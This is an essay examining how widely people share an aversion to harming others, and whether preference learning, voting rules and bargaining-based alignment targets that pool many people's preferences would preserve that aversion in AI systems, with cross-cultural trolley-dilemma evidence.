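# How widely people share an aversion to harming others, and whether pooled human preferences are a safe target for AI

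## Harm aversion, pooled preferences and the question between them

Harm aversion is a reluctance to cause another person suffering or loss. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, define it as "a distaste for harming others" and note wide agreement that avoiding harm is a universal moral principle. People show it when they condemn a cruel act, decline to carry one out, or give up money to spare a stranger pain.

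The same trait matters for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. Companies already train AI systems on the preferences of many people. If nearly everyone dislikes hurting others, a system that follows their combined preferences may, in some settings, avoid hurting people too. This reasoning depends on one claim about human psychology and another about what happens when a procedure combines many people's preferences into one result, and neither claim is obvious.

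### Judging, refusing and paying

The easiest way to measure harm aversion is to ask people whether an act is wrong. Much of this research uses sacrificial dilemmas, hypothetical cases in which harming one person would save several. In the best known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it permissible to flip a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (Miller and Cushman, 2013) reports that most people think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though both acts would kill one person and save five.

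Researchers can also give people a real chance to do harm and count how many refuse, as the social psychologist Dries Bostyn and colleagues did with electric shocks. Each participant met three volunteers with electrodes on their wrists, two of whom were about to receive a painful shock. The participant could do nothing, or could walk up to the third volunteer, look that person in the eye and press a button on their shoulder to send the shock there instead. But people can also refuse for reasons other than reluctance to harm. In Bostyn's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, one participant explains that fate had decided who was sitting where, and that they did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim.

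Payments give a finer measure of harm aversion because their size can vary. In the experiments that Yu and colleagues describe, people repeatedly choose between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The rate at which a person trades money against shocks measures their harm aversion. On average, people have demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves.

These measures overlap only partly. Yu and colleagues report that people who demanded more money to shock a stranger also gave more weight to the victim's pain when they judged what others had done. But a person can also judge an act wrong and then do it, which Yu and colleagues treat as one form of moral hypocrisy. The claim that most people are averse to harm is therefore not very informative without a specified measure.

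### Disliking the act and disliking the result

Miller and Cushman ask readers to imagine punching their own mother in the face. Part of the recoil, which they call outcome aversion, comes from the thought of her pain. They argue that another part, which they call action aversion, comes from the thought of swinging a fist at her, before the reader pictures any injury. One proposed explanation for action aversion is simple association, in which a child repeatedly hits people and sees them cry until hitting itself feels bad.

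*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people dislike performing a harmful act even when it hurts nobody. Some volunteers performed pretend harms, such as hitting a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a fake trouser leg) or firing a replica handgun in his face, after being told that nobody would be hurt. Others watched someone else do the same things, and a third group made similar movements for harmless purposes, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife. The researchers measured the narrowing of blood vessels, a sign of stress. While people waited for the act, their readings rose by an average of 75 units in those about to perform the pretend harm, 34 in those about to watch it and 29 in the harmless group.

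This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The researchers dropped 33 of their 108 participants from the bodily measurements, mostly for technical reasons, and on a questionnaire, people who watched reported feeling about as bad as people who acted.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, then asked whether condemning harm goes with dislike of the act or dislike of the result. They asked people about acts that look violent but hurt nobody, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife, and about seeing someone in pain, such as a person stepping on broken glass. Among 330 people, both kinds of dislike predicted condemnation of harm in sacrificial dilemmas about equally well, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.34. In a later experiment, they gave each set of questions to a separate group of 73 people and hid it among unrelated items. Dislike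 of the act correlated with condemnation at 0.49, and dislike of the result at only 0.15, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a group that size.

Reynolds and Conway (2018), in *Not just bad actions*, give good reason to think that concern for victims matters. They reproduced the pattern in two studies with 558 people, then examined the usual way of scoring the answers. A sacrificial dilemma sets one victim against several, so someone who hates suffering has a reason to spare the one and a reason to save the others. When Reynolds and Conway separated these two tendencies statistically, dislike of bad outcomes predicted both, but the usual scoring had cancelled them out. Miller and colleagues had also found, in a final experiment comparing different actions, that the unpleasantness of an act and the suffering expected from it each made a large, separate contribution.

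How much of harm aversion attaches to the act itself matters a good deal when people decide from a distance. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order, or pressing a button that releases a bomb, lacks the physical features that people have learned to associate with a victim's distress. Casting a ballot or clicking on the better of two chatbot answers lacks them too. These experiments did not test ballots or clicks, but to the extent that dislike of the act restrains people, that restraint could weaken when they express the preferences that are pooled.

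### How preferences get into an AI system

The main route is preference learning, which trains an AI system on people's comparisons of its outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores any response, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that about 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response. Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

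Suppose a user asks for a message that will humiliate a former friend. One response supplies it, and another declines and offers to help write an honest complaint. If 80 out of 100 annotators prefer the second response, a reward model that fits this split exactly will score it about 1.4 points higher, and training will make responses like it more common. The harm aversion of those 80 people has reached the system only as a judgement, because none of them had to refuse anyone or give anything up for their view.

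The procedure has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. Where they disagree, it treats the disagreement as noise around a single right answer. Many developers go further and replace each split with the majority's choice before fitting any scores, which would erase the 20 dissenters in the example. Halpern and colleagues also stress that the data are sparse. A small set of people compares a small set of responses, and the reward model has to extrapolate to prompts nobody rated and people nobody asked, so its scores are at best a rough estimate of humanity's preferences.

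Preferences can also enter through written rules. Some developers shape their systems with a document, often called a constitution, that sets out how the system should behave. The AI company Anthropic has one for its model, Claude. Carlsmith (2026), who helped draft it, discusses writing such documents in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, regards such documents as the point where alignment work has the most leverage. A developer or a government could hold a public consultation in which people propose and vote on principles for the rules.

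In a consultation, people compare general principles instead of individual responses, but their answers still have to be combined. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself a product of pooled preferences about principles, and that somebody must use discretion when two principles conflict.

### The argument under test

Set out in steps, the comforting thought is this:

1. Most people are averse to harming others.
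2. Pooling many people's preferences keeps what most of them share.
3. So an AI system aligned to the pool will not do serious harm.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers a closely related proposal, that AI systems could learn values from data about large numbers of people. Gabriel objects that people can be mistaken, so facts about what they do or believe cannot settle what anyone ought to do, and AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". That seems right, but the argument above makes a narrower claim, about avoiding serious harm. A system could do that and still fall well short of ethical, as many people do. Gabriel's objection therefore doesn't refute the narrower claim, and we need evidence to decide whether it is true.

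Most of the evidence about human beings bears on premise 1: studies of moral judgement, economic games, obedience experiments, and opinion surveys on war, torture and punishment. The mathematics of voting rules bears on premise 2, as do real votes, especially those in which a council and a whole electorate have decided the same sort of question, because the procedure can change while the population stays much the same. AI systems trained on pooled ratings provide a direct test of the conclusion. They are worth examining even if both premises hold, since training can fail to produce a system that follows the pooled preferences.

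Premise 1 is too weak to support the argument. A person can sincerely dislike hurting others and still do it when money, an instruction or anger at the victim outweighs that dislike. If most people are like that, their pooled choices will contain a good deal of harm, even though all of them are averse to it. The argument requires the premise that most people turn down the harmful option in the situations that matter for the system.

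### The share choosing harm

The relevant measure is the share choosing harm, which is the percentage of a group that picks or endorses the harmful option in a stated setting. A share that stays low across very different settings would support premise 1 in the form the argument needs. If the share varies widely, what the pooled preferences contain depends on where they came from.

People's aversion to harming others can vary widely. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each, which they could spend to protect another participant from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 cancelled the shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing left it at the highest level. Any money left at the end could grow up to tenfold. All 20 people kept some of it. Of 26 others who read a description of the situation, only 7% said they would keep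 any money at the other person's expense.

The jump from 7% to 100% somewhat exaggerates the difference. Those who read the description answered one question, whether to spend the £20 or keep it, while those in the laboratory made 20 graded choices and counted as keeping money if they held back a few pence even once. Still, the laboratory group kept £12.52 on average, compared with £1.53 for the readers, and the difference in format is unlikely to explain all of that gap.

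FeldmanHall and colleagues also asked 88 other people to predict the direction of the gap, and 74% expected participants to do less harm when the shocks were real. The researchers then tested the role of real stakes by running 15 people through nearly the whole procedure, including a meeting with the other participant and a sample shock, but with imaginary money and shocks. These people chose much as the group facing real money and shocks had. The groups were too small to show that the two situations are equivalent, but the result suggests that the bare description misled people more than the absence of real stakes did.

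Sacrificial dilemmas are harder to interpret, because the harmful option also prevents harm. In the experiment behind *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), participants believed they could press a button to shock one mouse and spare five, though the shock was fake. According to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*, 16% did not press the button when they faced the mice, compared with 34% in a hypothetical version. A larger share therefore chose harm in the real case, as with the £20, but here the additional people who pressed the button may have cared more about suffering.

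People's answers to earlier hypothetical dilemmas also did not predict whether they would press the button. The link was a little stronger in the study with human volunteers, which *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports in full. Across 794 participants, hypothetical answers moderately predicted real choices, though Bostyn calls the connection "very modest". Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly among the victims across the two rounds.

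Any figure for the share of people who avoid harming others should therefore be reported with who the victim was, what the chooser stood to gain, what had already happened, and what the question asked. Developers who pool preferences also face a difficult choice between what people say and what they do. If a developer had used the written answers in FeldmanHall's study, the pool would have shown a population that almost always protects the stranger, whereas the laboratory behaviour would have shown one in which everyone took some money and let the stranger feel some pain.

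## What voting and preference-learning rules do with a shared aversion to harm

Whether developers collect what people say or what they do, they need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual preferences into one collective result. Premise 2 of the argument, that pooling keeps what most people share, is a claim about such rules, and a small example can test it. In this example, a hundred people must choose between option A, which changes nothing, and option B, which slightly pleases 51 of them and ruins the other 49.

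Suppose all 100 people are averse to harm. B gives 51 of them a benefit worth 3 points each and takes 100 points from each of the other 49. The 51 each lose 2 points to their distaste at what happens to the others, so they end up 1 point better off and prefer B despite disliking the harm.

### Counting votes and adding up welfare

Under majority rule, B wins by 51 votes to 49. The size of the losses makes no difference, and neither does the distaste of the 51 unless it changes somebody's vote. If two of them lost 4 points to distaste instead of 2, they would switch sides and A would win by 51 to 49. Majority rule therefore preserves a shared aversion only where it decides individual votes, and an aversion that most people have but override disappears from the result.

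A utilitarian rule adds up everyone's gains and losses. B scores 51 − 4,900, or −4,849, so A wins with zero. The rule would still choose A if the 49 had much less to lose, because B wins only when each of them loses less than about 1.04 points.

Assigning the points is difficult because there is no agreed way to compare one person's ruin with another's mild pleasure. A designer might therefore first put everyone on a common scale, but this removes the information that protected the minority. If each person's best option counts as 1 and their worst as 0, the 51 each give one point to B, the 49 each give one point to A, and B again wins by 51 to 49.

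With many options, rescaling can even let one person decide the outcome. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers a rule that rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of spread, and then adds them up. Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and finds all others equally worthless. Most people would be nearly happy with many outcomes and hate many others. With a million options, Bob's favourite is about 1,000 units above everything else, while someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2 units between the two halves. Bob therefore outvotes almost 500 such people. With enough options he outvotes billions, and the rule selects his favourite outcome even if it involves hurting everyone else.

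People can also misstate how much they care. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies strategyproof rules, under which nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. One way to make a rule strategyproof is to hold a separate vote on each question and record only which side each person takes. But such a vote does not capture the difference between 1 point and 100 points, so B wins. The 49 need a rule that counts strength of feeling, and under such a rule the 51 could exaggerate theirs.

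### How preference learning magnifies a narrow majority

Preference learning starts from votes too, in the form of annotators' comparisons. Written out, with g for B's score minus A's, the Bradley–Terry formula is:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Solving the formula for the gap gives g = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer B. A split of 51 to 49 gives a gap of ln(51/49), about 0.04, which looks like near-indifference.

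The next stage of training, which penalizes departures from the original model, can greatly amplify that small gap. When there are only two responses, the ideal solution multiplies the original odds of B against A by the population's odds, p / (1 − p), raised to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically choose weights between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the population's odds to between the 10th and the 100th power.

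If the original model was equally likely to produce A and B, a weight of 0.01 gives odds of (51/49)^100, or about 55 to 1. The trained model then produces B about 98% of the time. Other splits give these results:

| Share who prefer B | Score gap | How often the model produces B (weight 0.1) | How often the model produces B (weight 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 2% | almost never |
| 49% | −0.04 | 40% | 2% |
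| 51% | 0.04 | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% | almost always |
| 80% | 1.39 | 99.9999% | almost always |

With the lower weight, two people changing their minds is enough to move the model from nearly always producing A to nearly always producing B. But the same effect strengthens a shared aversion to harm when most people act on it. If 80 out of 100 annotators reject a harmful response, a model trained with a weight of 0.1 should produce it about once in a million tries. Premise 2 holds up fairly well in such cases, because training turns a reluctance that most people share into a refusal with almost no exceptions.

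The original model also matters. If it produced A 99% of the time, the 51–49 split and a weight of 0.01 would raise B to only about 36%. A response that the original model never produces stays at zero however many people prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the loss of minority views from such a one-sided start "preference collapse" and reports it in two small language models. Dropping the penalty would not help the 49, because the ideal model would then always give the highest-scoring response, however narrow its lead (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026).

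Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to the original and one that keeps its responses varied. With the right setting, the model reproduces the population's split, so it would give B 51% of the time instead of 98%. They want models to represent a wider range of views, which seems a clear improvement for questions such as how to reduce income inequality. But it could be a step backwards for harm, because if 80% of people reject a harmful response, a proportional model would still produce it one time in five.

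### More than two options

Most requests to a language model have far more than two possible responses, and the rule implicit in preference learning then resembles the Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns points for its place in each voter's ranking. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. They show that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores, given unlimited comparisons and a learned score for each response that can vary freely. This is because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its real one, and a higher learned score always means a higher predicted win rate.

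If we add to the example a clumsier version of A that all 100 people like a little less than A, the 51 rank B first, then A, then the clumsy version. The 49 rank A first, then the clumsy version, then B. A wins 49% of its comparisons with B and 100% of those with its clumsy version, for an average of 74.5%. B wins 51% against each and averages 51%. A, the harmless option, now has the higher score, because the Borda count rewards broad acceptability and 49 people put B last.

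This protection is fragile, though. If the extra response is instead a clumsier version of B, B averages 75.5% and A only 49%. Rewording a response that nobody wanted has changed the result, even though everyone's opinion of A and B is the same. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which produce many variants of the same answer. They describe a form of training that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others.

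Developers also remove the protection when they replace each split with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. B beats both A and the clumsy version of A by 51 to 49, so B comes first.

Pooling can lose even a preference that everyone shares. A real reward model scores every response with one set of adjustable numbers, so improving its fit to one comparison can worsen its fit to another. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some populations and sets of responses, a simple reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order even though every annotator agrees on which is better. Other researchers have extended the proof to more complex models. These results don't indicate how often such failures happen, but they mean that premise 2 cannot hold as a general guarantee.

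These theorems need some care when applied to real systems. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists the loss of rare but important preferences among the risks that alignment inherits from the Borda count. But An and Du also repeat a caution from Dai and Fleisig, who point out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible responses and changes as developers collect more data.

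### What a comparison leaves out

The calculations so far assume that everyone picks their preferred option every time. Real annotators choose less consistently when their preference is weak, so their choices carry some information about how much they care. Suppose the 51 prefer B by only 0.1 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. Each of them would pick B about 52.5% of the time, while the 49 would almost always pick A. B would then win only about 27% of all comparisons, and training would suppress B.

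However, a person can be quite certain about a small benefit. If B gives each of the 51 a gain of 5 points and each of the 49 a loss of 500, the 51 pick B more than 99% of the time. B still wins narrowly, although total welfare falls by more than 24,000 points. The 49 can't show how large their loss is, because the most they can do is pick A every time. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that, under the usual models of choice, two populations can produce identical comparisons yet differ in which option gives them more total welfare.

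Better rules for using the same comparisons help only partly. One newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model directly on pairwise preferences without first scoring each response. Halpern and colleagues report that it has essentially the best possible guarantee against large losses of welfare when each annotator supplies a single comparison. But when one response beats every other by majority, the unpenalised version always chooses that response, which is B in the example.

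Collecting more information from each person may be more promising. Under suitable assumptions, two comparisons per annotator provide enough information about the mix of preferences in a population to use rules that favour broad approval over large gains for one group. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

Comparisons between responses don't record what conditions people attach to a preference or how strong it is. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people may want an AI system never to do something, to do it only on request, or to adapt it to the user's age. Someone who thinks a response should never appear and someone who thinks it's just a poor default would both click on the alternative, so the data don't show which of them was expressing a firm limit.

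### When a crowd corrects its members' mistakes

People sometimes disagree because of error rather than conflicting interests, and pooling their judgments can then work very well. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to votes on a question with a right answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and becomes more reliable as the group grows.

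If 101 people vote independently and each is right with probability 0.6, about 61 of them are right on average. The number seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority, so the group is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the group is right only about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that percentage further.

Preference learning with a penalty weight of 0.1 has almost the same effect, also turning 60% into 98% and 40% into 2%. This is useful when annotators disagree by accident. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably random noise, which favoring the majority more strongly helps to remove.

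The theorem does not justify choosing B. The 49 who reject B are not mistaken about what it would do to them, so adding voters would not reveal a truth they had missed. The theorem applies more naturally to questions of fact, such as whether a drug combination is dangerous or whether a policy would leave people destitute. People who are equally averse to harm can disagree about those questions.

Even there, correlated errors can reduce the benefit. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.7 on 80% of questions, but a shared misconception lowers this to 0.2 on the other 20%. Voters are still right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote of 101 people would get nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second wrong, so its overall accuracy would be about 80%, compared with 98% if each voter were independently right 60% of the time on every question. A million voters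 would do no better, because they would share the misconception.

People seem to share mistakes about harm. For example, 74% of outsiders misjudged how the £20 experiment would turn out. If each of 101 voters had only a 26% chance of being right, the majority would almost never be right.

### A majority that barely cares

Cederborg considers an AI system, far more powerful than a chatbot, that takes all its goals from billions of people. In this scenario, 51% of them agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the system hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Many voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires them to choose any option that beats every other in one-on-one votes. All of these rules would direct the system to hurt the 49%, even though the majority only faintly prefers it.

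Cederborg accepts that the criterion causes no such disaster in ordinary politics. Oppressing half a country is difficult and could start a civil war, so a majority with only a faint preference for it will not vote for it. Elected leaders also face constitutional limits. A sufficiently powerful system could remove the difficulty and the risk of war without changing that preference. Evidence from real elections may therefore understate how many people would choose harm if it had no drawbacks for them, because some voters may now be avoiding conflict more than harm.

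One reply is that solid majorities of this kind must be rare. People who agree about religion disagree about taxes, so the majority on one issue includes people who are in the minority on another. This matters when people vote once on a whole package of policies. Suppose the package contains ten choices like the one between A and B, each with a different, randomly chosen majority of 51. The chance of being on the winning side all ten times is about 0.1%, so nearly everyone would lose at least once and would vote against the package.

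If people vote on each question separately, however, B can win all ten votes without a solid majority, and nearly everyone is ruined at least once. Preference learning is closer to this kind of voting, because annotators usually judge one prompt at a time. The rarity of solid majorities is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

The other main reply is that a rule can take into account how strongly people feel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed that a highly advanced AI system should follow coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would agree they wanted if they knew more and had thought longer. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he argues that this need not be a majority vote, because a few people with strong preferences could outweigh many with weak ones. Most people would gain little from hurting animals, for instance, so a small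 group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. The same reasoning would save the 49 in the example. The argument is persuasive when victims and their defenders care more than anyone else, but such a rule would also give fanatics more influence because they feel strongly.

### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows how much power fanatics could gain. In the version of Yudkowsky's proposal that Cederborg examines, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the system will do as if a randomly drawn vote would settle the matter. This gives minorities some leverage, and Cederborg thinks the indifferent majority of 51% would immediately drop its wish to hurt the others, because it could no longer be certain of winning.

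Suppose a few people sincerely believe that all heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for it unless they get a better offer. Everyone else's delegates must treat that vote as having a real chance of deciding the outcome. These other delegates can rule out the worst punishment only by agreeing to a lesser one, which may still be terrible.

In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to the Arbital entry, and gave a numerical example. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good, and that having nothing is worth zero. For the other 99%, a random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so they would be slightly better off giving the 1% every resource in existence and keeping nothing.

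If the 1% wanted something only ten times as bad as heaven is good, the draw would be worth 0.89 to the others, who would give up at most about a tenth of what they could have had. So the worse the harm people want to inflict, the more they can demand. Even if the other 99% were all strongly averse to harm, their aversion would not protect them, because the 1% gets its bargaining power from their fear of suffering. Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason to reject the random draw as a starting point. But Cederborg points out that without the draw, a narrow but solid majority can again do whatever it likes.

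These arguments are about systems that nobody has built. In the comments on the 2025 post, Seth Herd replies that developers are much more likely to make advanced AI follow instructions than the values of all humanity. Cederborg answers that people might build an instruction-following system first and then use it to build one that follows humanity's values. Both may be right. If so, the arguments have little relevance to current chatbots but a good deal to the idea that humanity's pooled preferences would be a safe final target.

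### Changing the rule

In a 2023 post, Cederborg suggests that bargaining could avoid this outcome by ignoring any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person agrees that it should count. The fanatics would then lose their threat, because their wish to see heretics suffer would not count.

This restriction would help the 49 if the 51 like B because they enjoy seeing the others ruined, since it would remove that preference. But much real harm is a side effect of people pursuing something else. For example, the 51 may want cheap electricity from a dam that will flood the others' homes. Their preference is then about electricity, and on an ordinary reading the restriction leaves it untouched.

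A limit on harm would cover both cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe rules that maximise total welfare subject to a ceiling on how much any individual or group may lose. A ceiling of 10 points would rule out B however many people voted for it. Their mathematics requires a model of each person's welfare as a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, so somebody would still have to estimate how much B would harm the 49. They also show that random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides, is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. It would select B 51% of the time in the example, which illustrates that honest reporting does little to protect the victims.

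### What the theory needs from the evidence

The outcome under majority rule and preference learning depends mostly on whether more than half of people choose harm. With a penalty weight of 0.01, a trained model would almost never give a harmful response that 30% or 45% of annotators prefer, but would almost always give one that 55% prefer. Evidence that a change in wording or circumstances raises the share choosing harm from 45% to 55% would therefore matter more than evidence of a rise from 10% to 30%.

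Utilitarian and bargaining rules also depend on how strongly people care, which payments can help measure. Whether people's mistakes are correlated matters too. A wider pool should correct some errors if people in different countries misjudge harm in different ways, but if a situation misleads nearly everyone in the same direction, it will reproduce the error and make it look more certain.

Finally, the result depends on whether the victims belong to the pool. The 49 in the example could vote. Suppose instead that they live in another country, have not been born yet or never rate chatbot responses. B then wins by 51 votes to 0, and even the utilitarian sum favours it, because it leaves out the losses of the 49. Only the distaste of the people who benefit still counts against B, and at 2 points it does not outweigh their benefit of 3.

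## Moral judgements about harm compared across countries and small societies

If people everywhere judged harm in the same way, it would not matter much whose preferences developers pooled. But most studies of moral judgement have tested educated people in rich Western countries, who may not be typical. Researchers have since asked many of the same questions in dozens of countries and in small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers.

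### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The largest comparison, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. One part of the site presented three older trolley problems in random order and in ten languages, and visitors chose what the man in each problem should do.

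In Switch, the choice is whether to divert the runaway vehicle, and in Footbridge it is whether to push a large person into its path. In the third case, Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the vehicle stops only because it hits the one person, so that person's death saves the others.

On average across countries, 81% of visitors chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

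The level of acceptance varied much more. In an earlier survey, 81% of Americans, 63% of Russians and 52% of Chinese people accepted the sacrifice in Switch (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016, *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*). *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) cites figures for Footbridge of 39% for Americans and 22% for Chinese people.

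Awad and colleagues also found a large gap between the United States and China, but they warn that it exaggerates the difference between West and East, because the United States is among the Western countries most willing to accept the sacrifice and China is among the least willing in Asia. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance in a farming population in Nicaragua, so small societies are not always reluctant.

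These differences matter most in Footbridge. The average was 51% and countries varied widely, so most visitors from some countries must have favoured pushing, while most from others opposed it. Because preference learning can magnify a narrow majority, the mix of countries in the pool could determine which answer a model nearly always gives.

The Moral Machine figures for accepting sacrifices are probably too high for the general population, because men and younger people were overrepresented. Among the roughly 20,000 visitors who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Arutyunova and colleagues compared 659 people from Russia and three English-speaking countries, and found that men accepted sacrifices more than women did, and younger people more than older ones.

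Awad and colleagues linked the differences between countries to relational mobility, the ease with which people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, its correlation with accepting the sacrifice was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The link remained after they controlled for wealth, religiosity and individualism. They argue that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others. Someone who cannot easily replace a friend has more reason to avoid that impression, and may come to find the sacrifice unthinkable.

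This explanation is plausible, but the link comes mostly from Asian countries, and the analysis included only about six of them. The evidence that people trust someone less for endorsing a sacrifice is all from the West. If the explanation is right, some of the reluctance in these figures comes from concern about reputation rather than concern for the victim.

People can also refuse because they generally prefer to do nothing. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that the usual trolley cases make the sacrifice the active choice, so a refusal could reflect either this preference or respect for a rule against killing. Jiang and Harvey cite a study in which Chinese participants who refused to flip the switch most often explained that they had no right to intervene. The lower Chinese figures are therefore weak evidence that people in China are more averse to harm.

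Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, examined why pushing someone seems worse than flipping a switch. They recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries and varied whether sacrificing one person to save others required physical force. On a nine-point scale of acceptability, force lowered the average rating by 0.85 points in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern ones and 0.59 in Western ones. Parallel stories about a speedboat and drowning people gave similar results. The researchers excluded 81% of participants from their main analyses, often because they already knew the trolley problem, but the effect appeared in all three regions when they included everyone.

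Many cultures therefore seem to share a dislike of the physical act of harming someone. If that dislike weakens when people only vote or click, pooling preferences from more countries would not restore it.

### What people would do and what they think others accept

Answers also depend on whose opinion researchers ask for. Jiang and Harvey gave switch and footbridge dilemmas to 94 English and 94 Chinese people. For each dilemma, participants first estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, then gave the likelihood, from 0 to 100%, that they would carry it out themselves.

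In both groups, people rated their own likelihood of acting lower than they rated other people's approval. Only the estimates of approval in the switch cases averaged above 50. A developer who asks annotators what most people would accept could therefore get a more permissive answer than one who asks annotators what they would do themselves.

The two groups gave similar estimates of approval, but the Chinese participants said they were less likely to act. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants may care more about the people who would disapprove, and that people in both countries may like to think of themselves as more principled than others. The experiment tested neither explanation. Participants were also not asked whether they personally approved of the sacrifice, so we can't tell whether they were wrong about one another.

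Half of the dilemmas involved deaths and half involved severe injuries with no life-changing consequences, and this made no measurable difference to people's judgements. In the injury dilemmas, the harm was less severe for both the one person and the five, so the trade was still one against five. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore how bad a harm is.

### Whom to spare

The trolley cases give few details about the victims. The Moral Machine's main game, the subject of *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, 2018), gave more. Visitors saw a self-driving car heading for an unavoidable accident and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The accidents differed in nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

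The game drew 2.3 million people. They generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to favour women, law-abiding people and people of higher status, as Dezeen reported in *MIT surveys two million people to set out ethical framework*.

Researchers grouped the 130 countries with more than 100 respondents into three clusters by how similar their preferences were, according to the broadcaster KQED. The Western cluster includes the United States and most of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes most of Asia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France, Hungary and the Czech Republic. People in the Southern cluster had a much stronger preference for sparing the young than people in the Eastern cluster. They had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets than people in either of the other clusters.

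These respondents were also volunteers who came across a viral website, so the sample may be unrepresentative despite its size. A country needed little more than a hundred respondents to be included.

The preference for people of higher status is a problem for the argument that pooled human preferences are a safe target for AI. Even if every player disliked seeing people die, their combined choices still favoured some people's lives over others'.

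A small group can produce such a ranking. Suppose two victims differ only in status. Out of 100 people, 80 don't care about status and choose at random, while the other 20 always save the person of higher status. On average, 60 people then save the higher-status person, 40 of them by chance. Preference learning with a penalty weight of 0.1 would turn this 60% into about 98%, so a view held by only 20 of the 100 people would become almost a fixed rule. Language models learn from comparisons of this kind, and researchers have since tested them on Moral Machine cases.

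### Accidents, mistakes and intent

Online studies miss people who have no internet access. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett and colleagues, 2016) compared eight small societies with two Western communities, Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa. The small societies included the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Africa; the Himba, who are herders there; and people who fish and grow food on Yasawa, an island in Fiji (Medical Xpress, 2016).

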